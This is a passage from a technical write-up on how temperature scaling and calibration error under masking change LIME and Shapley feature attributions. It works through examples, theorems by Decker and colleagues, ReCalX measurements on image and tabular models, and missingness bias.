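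Interactions make a swap possible but do not guarantee one. If replacing $j$ by $i$ raises the logit whatever else is visible, $i$ ranks above $j$ at every temperature, however strong the interactions are. A swap can happen only if the replacement raises the logit for some sets of other visible segments and lowers it for others, as it does for A and B.

The proof assumes that LIME treats all segments alike, which is only approximately true when masks are drawn at random. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) ran LIME on one image with 16,384 masked inputs and two random seeds. The two explanations had a Jaccard index below 0.4, where 1 means they selected the same segments. The narrow proximity weight used in these runs makes LIME less stable, but segments with nearly equal weights can swap places by chance under any setting.

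### More than two classes

A two-class probability depends on a single logit difference, so the masked input with the larger difference has the higher probability at every temperature. With more classes, the probability depends on the difference from each rival class:

$$p_k(T)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{c\neq k}\exp\big(-(z_k-z_c)/T\big)}$$

Two masked inputs can then change places. The probabilities of the first class are:

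| Logits | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0) | 0.909 | 0.691 |
| (2, 0, −10) | 0.881 | 0.730 |

The model predicts the first class for both inputs at both temperatures. In the upper row, two other classes each have a logit 3 below that of the first class. In the lower row, one is 2 below and the other is 12 below, so the latter has negligible probability. At $T=1$, the class that is 2 below has a higher probability than the two upper-row classes combined. Raising the temperature increases the combined probability of those two classes, which becomes the larger above about $T=1.44$.

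The proof in the previous section does not apply here. Suppose an image has two segments, and the logits are (0, 0, 0) with both hidden. Segment A adds (3, 0, 0) and segment B adds (2, 0, −10). The LIME weights for the first class are 0.344 for A and 0.316 for B at $T=1$, but 0.276 for A and 0.314 for B at $T=2$. The segments' order changes even though every logit is a sum of segment effects.

Research on selective classification, in which a model declines to answer when its confidence is low, has found the same effect. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives a three-class example and shows that swaps cannot occur in two-class models. It argues that swaps need finely tuned logits and affect a vanishingly small share of inputs. That seems too strong, because two inputs may have equal confidence at only one temperature but remain swapped at temperatures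 beyond it. The pair in the table stays swapped at every temperature above 1.44. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a four-class example in which one of three images ranks second by confidence at $T=1$, first at $T=0.3$ and last at $T=3$. That image's three rival classes are equally likely, so its confidence is unusually sensitive to temperature.

Both papers compare the probability of each input's top class. LIME uses the probability of one class across all the masked inputs, including those where that class is no longer the most probable and a higher temperature may raise its probability. Temperature therefore has more opportunity to change how the inputs rank by probability, and checking the predicted classes would not reveal such a change.

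### LIME fitted to logits

The complications so far all come from softmax. If LIME is fitted to a model's logits instead of its probabilities, the effect of a temperature is simple. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) writes the coefficients of an unpenalised LIME model as

$$\beta=(Z^\top WZ)^{-1}Z^\top Wv$$

where $Z$ lists the masks, with an added column of ones for the intercept, $W$ holds the proximity weights, and $v$ holds the model's outputs. Only $v$ depends on the model. Replacing $v$ by $v/T$ divides every coefficient by $T$ and changes nothing else. The order, the signs and the proportions all stay the same, and so does $R^2$, because the residuals and the variation in the outputs shrink by the same factor.

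In the three-segment example, the weights for the logits are 2.25 for A, 3.25 for B and 4.25 for C. At $T=2.5$ they are 0.9, 1.3 and 1.7. B is ahead of A at every temperature, whereas the probability weights put A ahead until $T$ reaches 1.89. Calibrating with a single temperature therefore can't change which features a logit explanation ranks highest. It only changes the units. (A later section discusses whether to explain logits at all.)

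This holds for a two-class logit difference or a single class's raw logit, but not for the log-odds of one class against all others, $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, which Delaunay uses when there are more than two classes. For logits of (3, 0, 0), the log-odds of the first class are $3-\ln 2=2.31$ at $T=1$ and $1.5-\ln 2=0.81$ at $T=2$, whereas halving the first value would give 1.15. A temperature can therefore still alter the explanation of a multiclass model if the user has only probabilities and converts them to log-odds.

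Logit and probability explanations also rank features differently. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) found that the order of the most important features depended on whether the Shapley values explained log-odds or probabilities. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) compared rankings of the words in a prompt, using a method based on gradients instead of masking. The rankings for a token's logit and for its probability had a Spearman correlation of 0.62, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation between the rankings for the log-probability and the probability was 0.47. At any one input, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by the probability itself, so these two rankings presumably differ because the method combines gradients from several inputs with different probabilities.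 LIME also combines many inputs, so its rankings could change in the same way.

### What distance weights change

The three-segment example counted all masks equally. Under Garreau and Mardaoui's formula, the default proximity weights are 1 for the full image, 0.76 with one of three segments hidden, 0.24 with two hidden, and almost zero with all three hidden. As the weighting narrows further, only the full image and the images with one segment hidden still count, and each LIME weight approaches the drop from hiding that segment alone.

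| Weighting of masks | T | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 0.285 | 0.192 | 0.382 |
| Equal | 2.5 | 0.170 | 0.195 | 0.290 |
| Default distance weights | 1 | 0.121 | 0.100 | 0.191 |
| Default distance weights | 2.5 | 0.104 | 0.193 | 0.239 |
| One segment hidden | 1 | 0.002 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| One segment hidden | 2.5 | 0.044 | 0.192 | 0.192 |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2.5 lowers the total of the three LIME weights when all perturbed images are weighted equally, but raises it with the default distance weights, and B's weight almost doubles. Distance weights favour nearly complete images, which are the most saturated ones here, so a higher temperature has more saturation to undo. They also lower the temperature at which A and B swap ranks, from 1.89 to about 1.16. When only one segment is hidden at a time, A and B never swap, because no image shows a segment on its own,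 and that is the comparison that favours A.

The three-segment example exaggerates the influence of the distance weights. With more segments, most random masks hide about half of them and so have similar weights. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* shows by calculation that LIME's default settings come very close to equal weighting with 10 to 25 features, although the paper uses a somewhat wider kernel than Garreau and Mardaoui do. The rows for equal weighting are therefore the better guide for ordinary images.

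### What penalties change

By default, the image software uses ridge regression, which penalizes squared coefficients. The penalty adds $\lambda/n$ to the denominator $\alpha_1-\alpha_2$ in the formula for the gap between two weights, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $n$ is the number of masked inputs. This shrinks all gaps by the same factor at every temperature, so the penalty neither causes nor prevents a swap. With the default $\lambda=1$ and $n=1{,}000$, the added term is 0.001. The original denominator is about 0.125, because a quarter of the masks keep one segment and hide another, and the typical proximity weight of those masks is 0.5, so the gaps shrink by less than 1%.

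Tan and colleagues reach a very different conclusion about the penalty because they use another formula for the proximity weights. Their formula gives a mask that hides half of 20 segments a weight of about $10^{-70}$. The penalty then dominates the regression and pushes all LIME weights towards zero, so changing the temperature would have little visible effect. The distance formula in the software determines which case applies, so it is worth checking before comparing explanations.

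With a sparsity penalty, raising the temperature can remove a feature from the explanation. The Lasso penalises the absolute size of the coefficients, and with all eight masks counted equally it moves each weight towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. Suppose LIME is fitted to logits and that amount is 1. At $T=1$ the weights of 2.25, 3.25 and 4.25 become 1.25, 2.25 and 3.25. At $T=2.5$ the weights of 0.9, 1.3 and 1.7 become 0, 0.3 and 0.7, so A disappears from the explanation. Dividing the logits by $T$ has the same effect on the selection as multiplying the penalty by $T$. A user who calibrates with a temperature above 1 and leaves the Lasso penalty unchanged can therefore get a sparser explanation of the logits, even though the model's relative reliance on the segments is the same.

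Fixing the number of features at $K$, as the original LIME method does, avoids this. For logits, changing the temperature rescales the penalty at which each segment enters the Lasso but preserves the order in which they enter, so LIME chooses the same $K$ segments at every $T$. For probabilities, the choice can still change. In the example with $K=2$, LIME chooses A and C at $T=1$, but B and C at $T=2.5$. It gives the omitted segment a weight of exactly zero, which makes a small change in the ranking look like a large change in the explanation.

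### A zero that no temperature can remove

For tables of numbers, LIME works differently, and its distance weights can hide a feature completely. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, analysed this version, which sorts each feature's values into bins and records whether a new sample falls into the same bin as the original. They assumed normally distributed samples, no penalty, and a model whose output is a linear function of its inputs, such as the logit of a logistic regression. The average LIME weight of feature $j$ is then

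$$\beta_j=\frac{-a_j\,\theta_j}{\alpha_j(1-\alpha_j)}$$

where $a_j$ is the model's own coefficient. The quantities $\theta_j$ and $\alpha_j$ (unrelated to the $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ above) depend on the data, the edges of the bin and the bandwidth, which sets how quickly the proximity weights fall with distance. They do not depend on the model. A temperature turns $a_j$ into $a_j/T$ and so divides the weight by $T$, as it does for images.

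The bandwidth matters more. It determines the centre of the weighted samples, and if that centre lies exactly halfway between the two edges of the bin, $\theta_j$ is zero and so is the feature's weight, however large $a_j$ is and whatever the temperature. Garreau and von Luxburg expect a penalty to make this more likely. LIME for images doesn't have this problem with linear models, because Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the bandwidth has no effect on the weights in that case.

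## Theorems linking calibration error to feature importance

The derivation above shows how temperature changes LIME's weights, but not whether the new weights are better. Decker and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) give two theorems relevant to that question. One concerns feature importance averaged over a whole dataset, and the other concerns the explanation of a single prediction.

### Predictive power

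The first theorem is about how much a set of features helps a model predict the true label. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) calls this the set's predictive power and defines it as the model's average loss with no features minus its average loss with the features in the set. The Shapley values of this quantity, called SAGE values, measure each feature's global importance. Computing them requires true labels because they divide up a reduction in loss. Ordinary LIME weights and Shapley values divide up a predicted probability, so averaging them over many photographs gives something different.

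Decker and colleagues adapt the definition to masked inputs and use cross-entropy as the loss:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f_\emptyset(X)_Y\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f_S(X)_Y\big]$$

Here $f_S(X)$ is the model's list of class probabilities when only the features in $S$ are visible, and the subscript $Y$ marks the probability of the true class. $f_\emptyset(X)$ is the output when all features are hidden.

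### Splitting the loss into information and calibration error

Take all the inputs that receive the same list of probabilities $p$ under one mask, and let $q$ be the true class frequencies among them. Their average loss is

$$-\sum_k q_k\log p_k=-\sum_k q_k\log q_k+\sum_k q_k\log\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of $q$, which measures how uncertain the label still is once the model's output is known. The second is the KL divergence from the frequencies to the probabilities. Averaged over all inputs, the second term becomes the KL calibration error. The first becomes $H(Y)-I(f_S(X);Y)$, where $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the labels and the mutual information $I$ is the amount by which the model's output reduces it. So

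$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f_S(X)_Y\big]=H(Y)-I(f_S(X);Y)+\mathrm{CE}_{KL}(f_S)$$

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Jochen Bröcker, 2008) proved a split of this kind for every strictly proper score, meaning every loss for which the true frequencies are the unique best prediction.

Suppose the fully masked input is always the same, for example an all-black picture. The model then gives every photograph the same list $f_\emptyset$, which carries no information about the label, and the average loss is $H(Y)$ plus the divergence from the overall class frequencies $P_Y$ to that list. Subtracting the two losses gives the theorem:

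$$v(S)=\underbrace{D_{KL}(P_Y\,\|\,f_\emptyset)}_{\text{baseline bias}}+\underbrace{I(f_S(X);Y)}_{\text{information}}-\underbrace{\mathrm{CE}_{KL}(f_S)}_{\text{calibration error}}$$

Every unit of calibration error on masked inputs therefore takes a unit off the measured importance of the visible features.

### A ranking reversed by overconfidence

Suppose a model classifies pet photographs, half of dogs and half of cats, and each photograph has two segments, a face and a collar. When both segments are hidden, the model always gives "dog" a probability of 0.3. When only the face is visible, it predicts "dog" for half the photographs and "cat" for the other half, with a confidence of 0.95, and is right 80% of the time for each class. When only the collar is visible, it also predicts each class half the time, but with a confidence of 0.70, and is right 70% of the time.

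The baseline bias is the divergence from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.3, 0.7), which is 0.087 in natural-log units. The other terms are:

| Visible | Information | Calibration error | Predictive power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.193 | 0.140 | 0.140 |
| Collar | 0.082 | 0 | 0.169 |

The face provides more than twice as much information about the label as the collar does, but the collar gets the higher score because the model is overconfident when given only the face. With two features, the difference between the SAGE values equals the difference between these two predictive powers, so the collar ranks first regardless of the model's output when both are visible. If the confidence on the face were 0.99 with the same accuracy, the calibration error would be 0.429 and the face's predictive power would be −0.15. The model's loss would then be lower with neither feature than with the face alone.

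The baseline bias doesn't affect the ranking. It adds 0.087 to the predictive power of every non-empty set, and the Shapley formula divides that amount equally among the features.

### When the fully masked input still shows something

The derivation assumes that the fully masked prediction is the same for every photograph. Replacing every pixel with zero or a fixed dataset average guarantees this. Blurring doesn't, because a blurred beach still looks different from a blurred forest. LIME's default for images doesn't either, because it replaces each segment with its own mean colour, which leaves a coarse mosaic of the photograph.

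Without that assumption, the same split of the loss applies to the fully masked prediction, and the result is

$$v(S)=\mathrm{CE}_{KL}(f_\emptyset)-I(f_\emptyset(X);Y)+I(f_S(X);Y)-\mathrm{CE}_{KL}(f_S)$$

For a constant prediction, the first term equals the baseline bias and the second is zero, which gives the stated theorem. The theorem also holds for a varying prediction that is independent of the label, if the baseline bias is averaged over inputs. In general, any information about the label in the fully blurred picture lowers every set's score by the same amount, so the sets keep their order by predictive power. If a perfectly calibrated model classified 60% of fully blurred pets correctly, with a confidence of 0.6 for each prediction, its score for the face would be 0.193 − 0.020 = 0.173.

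Decker and colleagues also state the corollary that predictive power equals the mutual information if the model is perfectly calibrated under every mask. With blurring, predictive power equals the information gained beyond the blurred picture.

Covert and colleagues had already derived a similar result for the Bayes classifier, the ideal model that outputs the true class probabilities given the visible features. They average the model's predictions over the hidden features instead of replacing those features with stand-in values. The prediction with no visible features is then constant by definition, which avoids the problem of the varying baseline.

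The corollary covers many calibrated models besides the Bayes classifier, but for those models the information is only what reaches the model's output, whereas for the Bayes classifier it is all the information the visible features contain about the label. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) separates the two by splitting the log loss into calibration error, information lost between the features and the score, and uncertainty that remains even with the features known. The model in the paper's example gives every case a probability of 0.5, like the earlier model of dog photographs, although the true probability is 0.9 for half the cases and 0.1 for the rest. It loses 0.368 units of information, which no correction applied to the constant 0.5 can recover.

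### The bound for a single explanation

The second theorem concerns an explanation $\phi(x)$ of one prediction. Decker and colleagues compare it with $\phi^*(x)$, the explanation the model would yield if it were perfectly calibrated under every mask. With $d$ features and a probability of at least $1-\delta$, they state that

$$\frac1d\,\|\phi(x)-\phi^*(x)\|_2^2\;\le\;2\,\mathrm{CE}^{\max}_{KL}+\sqrt{8\log(1/\delta)}$$

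where $\mathrm{CE}^{\max}_{KL}$ is the largest calibration error under any mask. They conclude that reducing calibration error on unmasked inputs is not enough.

At $\delta=0.05$, the second term is $\sqrt{8\times 2.996}\approx 4.9$. But a Shapley value of a probability lies between −1 and 1, so the squared difference between two such values is at most 4. The bound therefore holds for any two Shapley values, even if the model has no calibration error. The second term falls below 4 only when $\delta$ exceeds $e^{-2}\approx 0.135$, and at $\delta=0.5$ it is still 2.35.

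The $\sqrt{8\log(1/\delta)}$ term appears to come from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a bounded random quantity strays above its mean and gives exactly this value for one draw from an interval of length 4. The inequality is most useful for an average of many independent draws, where the term shrinks as the number of draws grows. An explanation of one prediction involves a single input, so neither more calibration data nor more masks make the term smaller. The first term, $2\,\mathrm{CE}^{\max}_{KL}$, is more useful, and it bounds the expected error on its own.

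### A bound on the expected error of LIME's weights

To derive it, we must define the ideal explanation, because perfect calibration alone doesn't determine one. Even a constant prediction can be calibrated. The natural choice is the one used for the head and background, which replaces each prediction on a masked input with the true class frequencies among inputs that get the same prediction. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado explain that no other correction based only on the model's output has a lower expected loss.

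Let $u_S$ be the error in the explained class's probability when $S$ is visible, so the model's probability minus the corresponding frequency. Pinsker's inequality says that the squared gap between two probabilities of one class is at most half the KL divergence between the full lists. Averaging over inputs gives

$$\mathbb{E}[u_S^2]\le\tfrac12\,\mathrm{CE}_{KL}(f_S)$$

Now suppose LIME uses all $2^d$ masks with equal weight and no penalty. Each weight is then a difference of two means, as before, so the error in segment $j$'s weight is

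$$w_j-w_j^*=2\cdot\frac{1}{2^d}\sum_S s_j(S)\,u_S$$

where $s_j(S)$ is 1 if $S$ contains $j$ and −1 if it does not. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, and so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w_j-w_j^*)^2\big]\le\frac{4}{2^d}\sum_S\mathbb{E}[u_S^2]\le 2\,\mathrm{CE}^{\max}_{KL}$$

The same limit holds for each Shapley value. Its error is a weighted average of differences between two $u_S$ terms, and the square of a difference is at most twice the sum of the two squares.

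For equal-weight LIME, the result can be sharpened. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* treats these weights as Banzhaf values, another idea from game theory, and shows that the matrix that computes them has a spectral norm of $2^{1-d/2}$. (The spectral norm is the most by which a matrix can stretch a list of numbers.) It follows that

$$\sum_{j=1}^{d}(w_j-w_j^*)^2\le\frac{4}{2^d}\sum_S u_S^2$$

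The expected sum of the squared errors of all the weights is at most $2\,\mathrm{CE}^{\max}_{KL}$, the same bound as for a single weight, so their expected mean is at most $2\,\mathrm{CE}^{\max}_{KL}/d$. The factor of $1/d$ matters because the weights themselves get smaller as segments are added. By the same argument, the squares of all the LIME weights for one photograph add up to at most 1.

The inequality above holds with equality in the head-and-background example. The model's scores differ from the frequencies by 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.2, and four times the mean square of these differences is 0.10. The weights were off by 0.3 for the head and 0.1 for the background, and the sum of their squared errors is also 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10. Pinsker's inequality gives a looser bound of 0.18, which is twice the average of the four KL divergences (0.154, 0.023, 0.023 and 0.154).

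### From an average to a probability

Markov's inequality turns a bound on an average into a probability statement. A quantity that is never negative exceeds its mean divided by $\delta$ with a probability of at most $\delta$. For a randomly chosen input, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$,

$$\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d}(w_j-w_j^*)^2\le\frac{2\,\mathrm{CE}^{\max}_{KL}}{d\,\delta}$$

In their earlier workshop paper, Decker and colleagues measured a largest error of 0.014 for a DenseNet, an image classifier, after recalibrating it with ReCalX. Taking that figure as $\mathrm{CE}^{\max}_{KL}$, the limits on the mean squared error of ten weights are:

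| Probability | Theorem as stated | Markov, equal-weight LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.38 | 0.006 |
| 80% | 3.62 | 0.014 |
| 95% | 4.92 | 0.056 |

A mean square of 0.056 corresponds to a typical error of 0.24 per weight. This is still large, because ten weights whose squares add up to 1 have a typical size of 0.32. At 50% the typical error is at most 0.075. The bound is informative about most explanations of a well-calibrated model, but weak as a near-certain guarantee. Before recalibration, the DenseNet's largest error was about 0.35, and the Markov limit at 95% would be 1.4. That limit excludes nothing, because the mean squared difference between two sets of ten weights cannot exceed 0.4 when the squares in each set add up to at most 1.

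Both bounds are also hard to apply because the theorem requires the calibration error under each individual mask, and 72 segments have more than $10^{21}$ masks. Experiments instead pool many masks with the same masking level. If the model is overconfident when the face is visible and underconfident when the collar is visible, the two errors can cancel in the pool, so the pooled error can be much smaller than the worst error for one mask.

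The bound on expected error for equal-weight LIME still holds when the pooled calibration error at each masking level replaces the error for each mask, but the reference explanation is weaker. This reference replaces each probability with the class frequency among all inputs that have the same predicted probabilities and the same masking level, whichever segments are visible. The derivation is otherwise the same. The bound then limits the distance to an explanation that is calibrated for each masking level, but perhaps not for each segment.

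### Recalibration that preserves information

Calibration error is only one of the terms in predictive power, so a correction that removes it by making the outputs less informative may not improve the importance scores. Suppose a two-class model gives the positive class a probability of 0.9 for one group of inputs and 0.7 for another group of the same size, and is calibrated on both. Merging the groups into one score of 0.8 keeps the model calibrated but loses 0.032 nats of information. Histogram binning can cause this kind of loss because it replaces all the scores in a range with a single frequency.

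Temperature scaling does not change the mutual information between the model's output and the label. Applying a function to the output cannot add information about the label, and temperature scaling loses none because it can be reversed. Raising each scaled probability to the power $T$ and renormalising returns the original probabilities.

This argument depends on using the full list of probabilities. With more than two classes, temperature scaling can reverse the order of two inputs' probabilities for a class, as the three-class example showed. It can also give different results for inputs that share a probability for that class but divide the rest differently among the other classes. Neither effect changes the mutual information in the theorem, which concerns the full list. However, the information carried by the single probability that LIME explains can change, and the theorem doesn't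 rule this out.

ReCalX also qualifies, because its temperature is constant for any fixed mask. Pooling its outputs across perturbation levels can lose information, because a two-class logit of 2 at $T=1$ and a logit of 4 at $T=2$ both become 0.881. The theorem avoids this problem by considering one mask at a time.

When the information stays fixed, reducing cross-entropy on masked inputs reduces calibration error by the same amount, so a method can fit temperatures by minimising cross-entropy without estimating the calibration error. In the pet example, the face-only and collar-only inputs have the same masking level and so share a temperature. The best shared temperature, about 1.89, lowers the confidence to 0.83 on the face and 0.61 on the collar. This cuts the face's calibration error from 0.140 to 0.002 but raises the collar's from zero to 0.018. If the fully masked prediction stays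 at 0.3, the predictive powers become 0.278 for the face and 0.152 for the collar. The face now ranks first, which is the correct order by information content, even though the collar's calibration got worse.

### Lower error without a better explanation

The theorems show that calibration error can distort feature importance, and the derived bound limits the expected distortion. But reducing calibration error does not necessarily improve every explanation. Errors in LIME's regression targets sometimes cancel, so the actual distortion can rise even as the bound falls.

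Suppose a model estimates the probability that each photograph in a collection shows a dog. Under every mask, a quarter of the photographs score 0.8, half score 0.6 and a quarter score 0.4, and the share of dogs in each group is 0.1 lower than the score. One photograph with two segments scores 0.8 with both visible, 0.6 with either one alone and 0.4 with neither, so both LIME weights are 0.2. Perfect calibration would change these scores to 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, but both weights would stay at 0.2 because the model's constant excess of 0.1 cancels in every subtraction.

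The best temperature for this collection is about 1.6, and ReCalX would find the same one at every masking level. It lowers the calibration error under every mask from 0.023 to 0.014, but it also moves the explanation away from the ideal one. The photograph's scores become 0.704, 0.563, 0.563 and 0.437, and both weights fall to 0.13. The model's error was a shift towards "dog", which a temperature cannot remove. This temperature only pulls the scores towards 0.5, which shrinks differences that were correct.

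A guarantee for an individual explanation would need a limit on the error of each probability used in it. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* shows that if two models never differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on any masked input, the mean squared difference between their Shapley values or equal-weight LIME weights is at most $4\varepsilon^2$, or 0.01 for $\varepsilon=0.05$. Calibration error cannot be used as $\varepsilon$ because it is an average over inputs and can be small even when a few probabilities are badly wrong.

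Even exact probabilities would not fix flaws in the explanation method itself. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2025) finds that LIME and Shapley values for single predictions can fail to identify locally important features even when the features are independent and the computation is exact. The theorem's ideal explanation $\phi^*$ comes from the same method, so moving closer to it does not correct these failures.

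## Measurements on masked inputs: wrong confidence and shifted classes

The bounds above depend on calibration error under masking, but the usual procedure fits the temperature to unmasked data. Hiding half of a photograph generally makes a classifier less accurate, and the fitted temperature remains correct only if the logits shrink enough to match the lower accuracy. Masking can also shift a model's predictions towards a different class, and changing the temperature can't correct that.

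### A clean temperature under masking

Decker and colleagues tested whether the temperature carries over. For tables, they used a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and a ResNet adapted to tabular data on four datasets, and replaced hidden features with their means. For images, they used four ImageNet classifiers: the convolutional networks ResNet50 and DenseNet121, a Vision Transformer (ViT), and SigLIP, which matches images to text and so can classify them without being trained on the ImageNet labels. They replaced the hidden parts of each image with zeros or with a blurred version. They then estimated the KL calibration error at a range of masking levels, for the original model, for the model with one temperature fitted on clean validation data, and for the model with ReCalX. The largest errors for the image models were:

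| Stand-in | Model | Original | Clean temperature | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| Zeros | DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| Zeros | ViT | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| Zeros | SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |
| Blur | ResNet50 | 0.416 | 0.166 | 0.014 |
| Blur | DenseNet121 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.009 |
| Blur | ViT | 0.037 | 0.056 | 0.007 |
| Blur | SigLIP | 0.055 | 0.025 | 0.010 |

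The earlier two-class model, which is right 80% of the time, would have an error close to ResNet50's original 0.418 if its confidence were 0.99, close to 0.181 at a confidence of 0.96, and close to 0.013 at 0.86. The clean temperature removes more than half of ResNet50's largest error, but by this comparison the model is still badly overconfident. The same temperature increases the ViT's error with both stand-ins.

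The tabular results are less favourable to ordinary scaling. The clean temperature raised the largest error in seven of the eight combinations of network and dataset, for example from 0.476 to 0.596 for the MLP on Credit and from 0.863 to 1.017 for the ResNet on Pol. The largest error fell only for the MLP on Pol, from 0.674 to 0.652. Errors averaged over masking levels rose in the same seven cases.

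ReCalX had the lowest maximum error in all sixteen comparisons. It cut the maximum error by more than 80% for every image model, but only from 0.083 to 0.077 for the tabular ResNet on Credit, though the average error there halved. The MLP on Pol still had a maximum error of 0.168 after ReCalX.

The absolute values for ImageNet may be inaccurate because the KL error covers all 1,000 class probabilities, each estimate may use as few as 5,000 images, and the estimator is unbiased only in the limit of large samples. Comparisons between versions of the same model are probably more reliable. In their earlier workshop experiment, masking with zeros, Decker and colleagues found maximum errors after ReCalX within about 0.005 of these figures for a DenseNet, a ViT and SigLIP.

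### Why a clean temperature can backfire

A model can be underconfident on clean inputs and overconfident on masked ones. Suppose a two-class model has a confidence of 0.80 on both clean photographs and masked copies, but is right on 88% of the clean photographs and only 60% of the masked copies. The best temperature for the clean photographs is about 0.70, which raises the confidence to 0.88 on both sets. On the masked copies, this increases the calibration error, measured as KL divergence in nats, from 0.105 to 0.252.

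This may be what happened to the ViT, since Hekler and colleagues found that many newer image models are underconfident on ordinary test images. The figures alone cannot confirm it, because KL error does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. They do show that a model can be well calibrated on clean data but less so on the inputs LIME uses.

Across ten tabular datasets, the error of both networks tended to rise steadily as Decker and colleagues masked more features. Most of the image models followed the same pattern, but ResNet50's error on images masked with zeros was highest at low masking levels. Lightly masked photographs resemble clean ones, which would explain why a temperature fitted on clean images helped ResNet50 so much.

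The maximum error may not be the one that matters most for LIME, because most of its random masks hide about half of the segments. A large error on almost fully masked images would therefore barely affect LIME's regression. The same error could distort Shapley values much more, because their regression weights are largest when almost all or almost none of the segments are masked.

### Fitting ReCalX

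Decker and colleagues fit ReCalX's temperatures as follows:

1. Divide the masking levels from 0 to 1 into ten bins of equal width.
2. Take 200 labelled validation examples. For each example and each bin, draw ten random sets of features whose masking level falls in that bin, and replace those features with the stand-in. This gives 2,000 masked inputs per bin, or 20,000 in total.
3. Run the classifier on the masked inputs and keep the true label of the original example for each one.
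4. In each bin, find the temperature that minimises cross-entropy. Decker and colleagues start at $T=1$ and use L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm.
5. When explaining a prediction, work out the masking level of each masked input and divide its logits by the temperature of the matching bin.

Written as a formula, the temperature for bin $b$ is

$$T_b=\arg\min_{T>0}\ \sum_{i=1}^{200}\ \sum_{j=1}^{10}-\log\,\mathrm{softmax}\big(z(x_i,S_{ij})/T\big)_{y_i}$$

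where $z(x_i,S_{ij})$ is the list of logits for example $i$ when only the features in $S_{ij}$ are visible, and $\frac{b-1}{10}\le 1-|S_{ij}|/d\le\frac{b}{10}$. Each fit is an ordinary temperature fit, so everything derived earlier about the single minimum still applies.

The 2,000 inputs in a bin come from only 200 labeled photographs, so they are not independent, and they cover at most 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. One temperature per bin is simple enough to fit anyway, and Decker and colleagues report that a few hundred validation examples are enough for most of the possible improvement. Adding bins generally lowered the error further, with little gain beyond ten.

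Before ReCalX, *Post Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) fitted a calibrator on a validation set perturbed at several levels, to prepare it for data that differ from the training data. ReCalX uses the explanation method's own masking as the perturbation and keeps a separate temperature for each masking level.

Connecting ReCalX to LIME takes slightly more work than the wrapper for a single temperature, because LIME passes the masked inputs to the prediction function but not the masks. Passing the masks along is safer than having the wrapper count the segments that differ from the original, since that count misses any segment that already looked like its replacement, such as the black border of a brain scan masked with black. The wrapper also needs a fixed rule for a masking level exactly on the boundary between two bins. This comes up often with LIME, because masks that hide exactly half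 the segments are the most common kind when the number of segments is even.

The calibration set should use the same stand-in for masked regions as the explanation. DenseNet121's original maximum error was 0.377 with zeros and 0.071 with blur, so a temperature fitted for one may be wrong for the other. Decker and colleagues found that errors under different stand-ins can be strongly correlated, but their main image results do not cover LIME's default, which fills each masked segment with its own mean colour.

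### A lower score from the same logit

Using several temperatures can make a segment appear important even when hiding it doesn't change the model's logit. Suppose a two-class model gives a masked input a logit of 2 in a bin with $T=1$, which corresponds to a probability of 0.881. Hiding one more segment moves the input into a bin with $T=2$, but the logit remains 2. The probability drops to 0.731, so the segment appears to contribute 15 percentage points.

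To see what this does to an explanation, take a model that gives every version of a two-segment image a logit of 2. The unmasked image has $T=1$, and the other three inputs have $T=2$. With equal weights, each segment's LIME weight is

$$\frac{0.881+0.731}{2}-\frac{0.731+0.731}{2}=0.075$$

Without ReCalX, both weights would be zero. ReCalX also raises the Shapley values from zero to 0.075. If the explained class has a logit of −2 instead, its probability rises from 0.119 to 0.269 when a segment is masked, and both weights become −0.075.

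With more segments, the effect on each one is smaller. In an image with 72 segments, if $T$ is 1 for masking levels below one half and 2 for the rest, a constant logit of 2 gives every segment a weight of about 0.014. This shift is unlikely to displace an important segment, but it could turn a slightly negative weight positive. It is the same for all segments here because it depends only on how many of them the mask hides. In practice, the temperatures of neighbouring bins may well be much closer than 1 and 2.

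If the model is right 88% of the time at a logit of 2 on lightly masked images and 73% of the time on heavily masked ones, both probabilities are calibrated, and the lower one is not an error. But the LIME weight then combines the model's response to a segment with the loss of reliability from masking any part of the image. Users interested only in the response to the segment can compare the ReCalX explanation with one computed from the unscaled logits.

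### When masking changes the predicted class

ReCalX corrects a model's confidence but does not change which class it predicts. This is a problem if masking itself pushes the model towards a particular class. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that blacking out pixels skews an image classifier's predictions towards unrelated classes and interferes with its use of the remaining pixels. In their case study, LIME explanations became inconsistent and indistinguishable from random ones.

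Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) give a medical example in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. A ViT correctly detects a tumour in a brain scan, even when it sees only part of the relevant area. When they black out irrelevant patches, the model predicts "healthy" although the tumour is still visible. Across many scans, predictions drifted towards "healthy" even when they avoided masking the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be.

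Following Jain and colleagues, they measure missingness bias by counting predicted classes:

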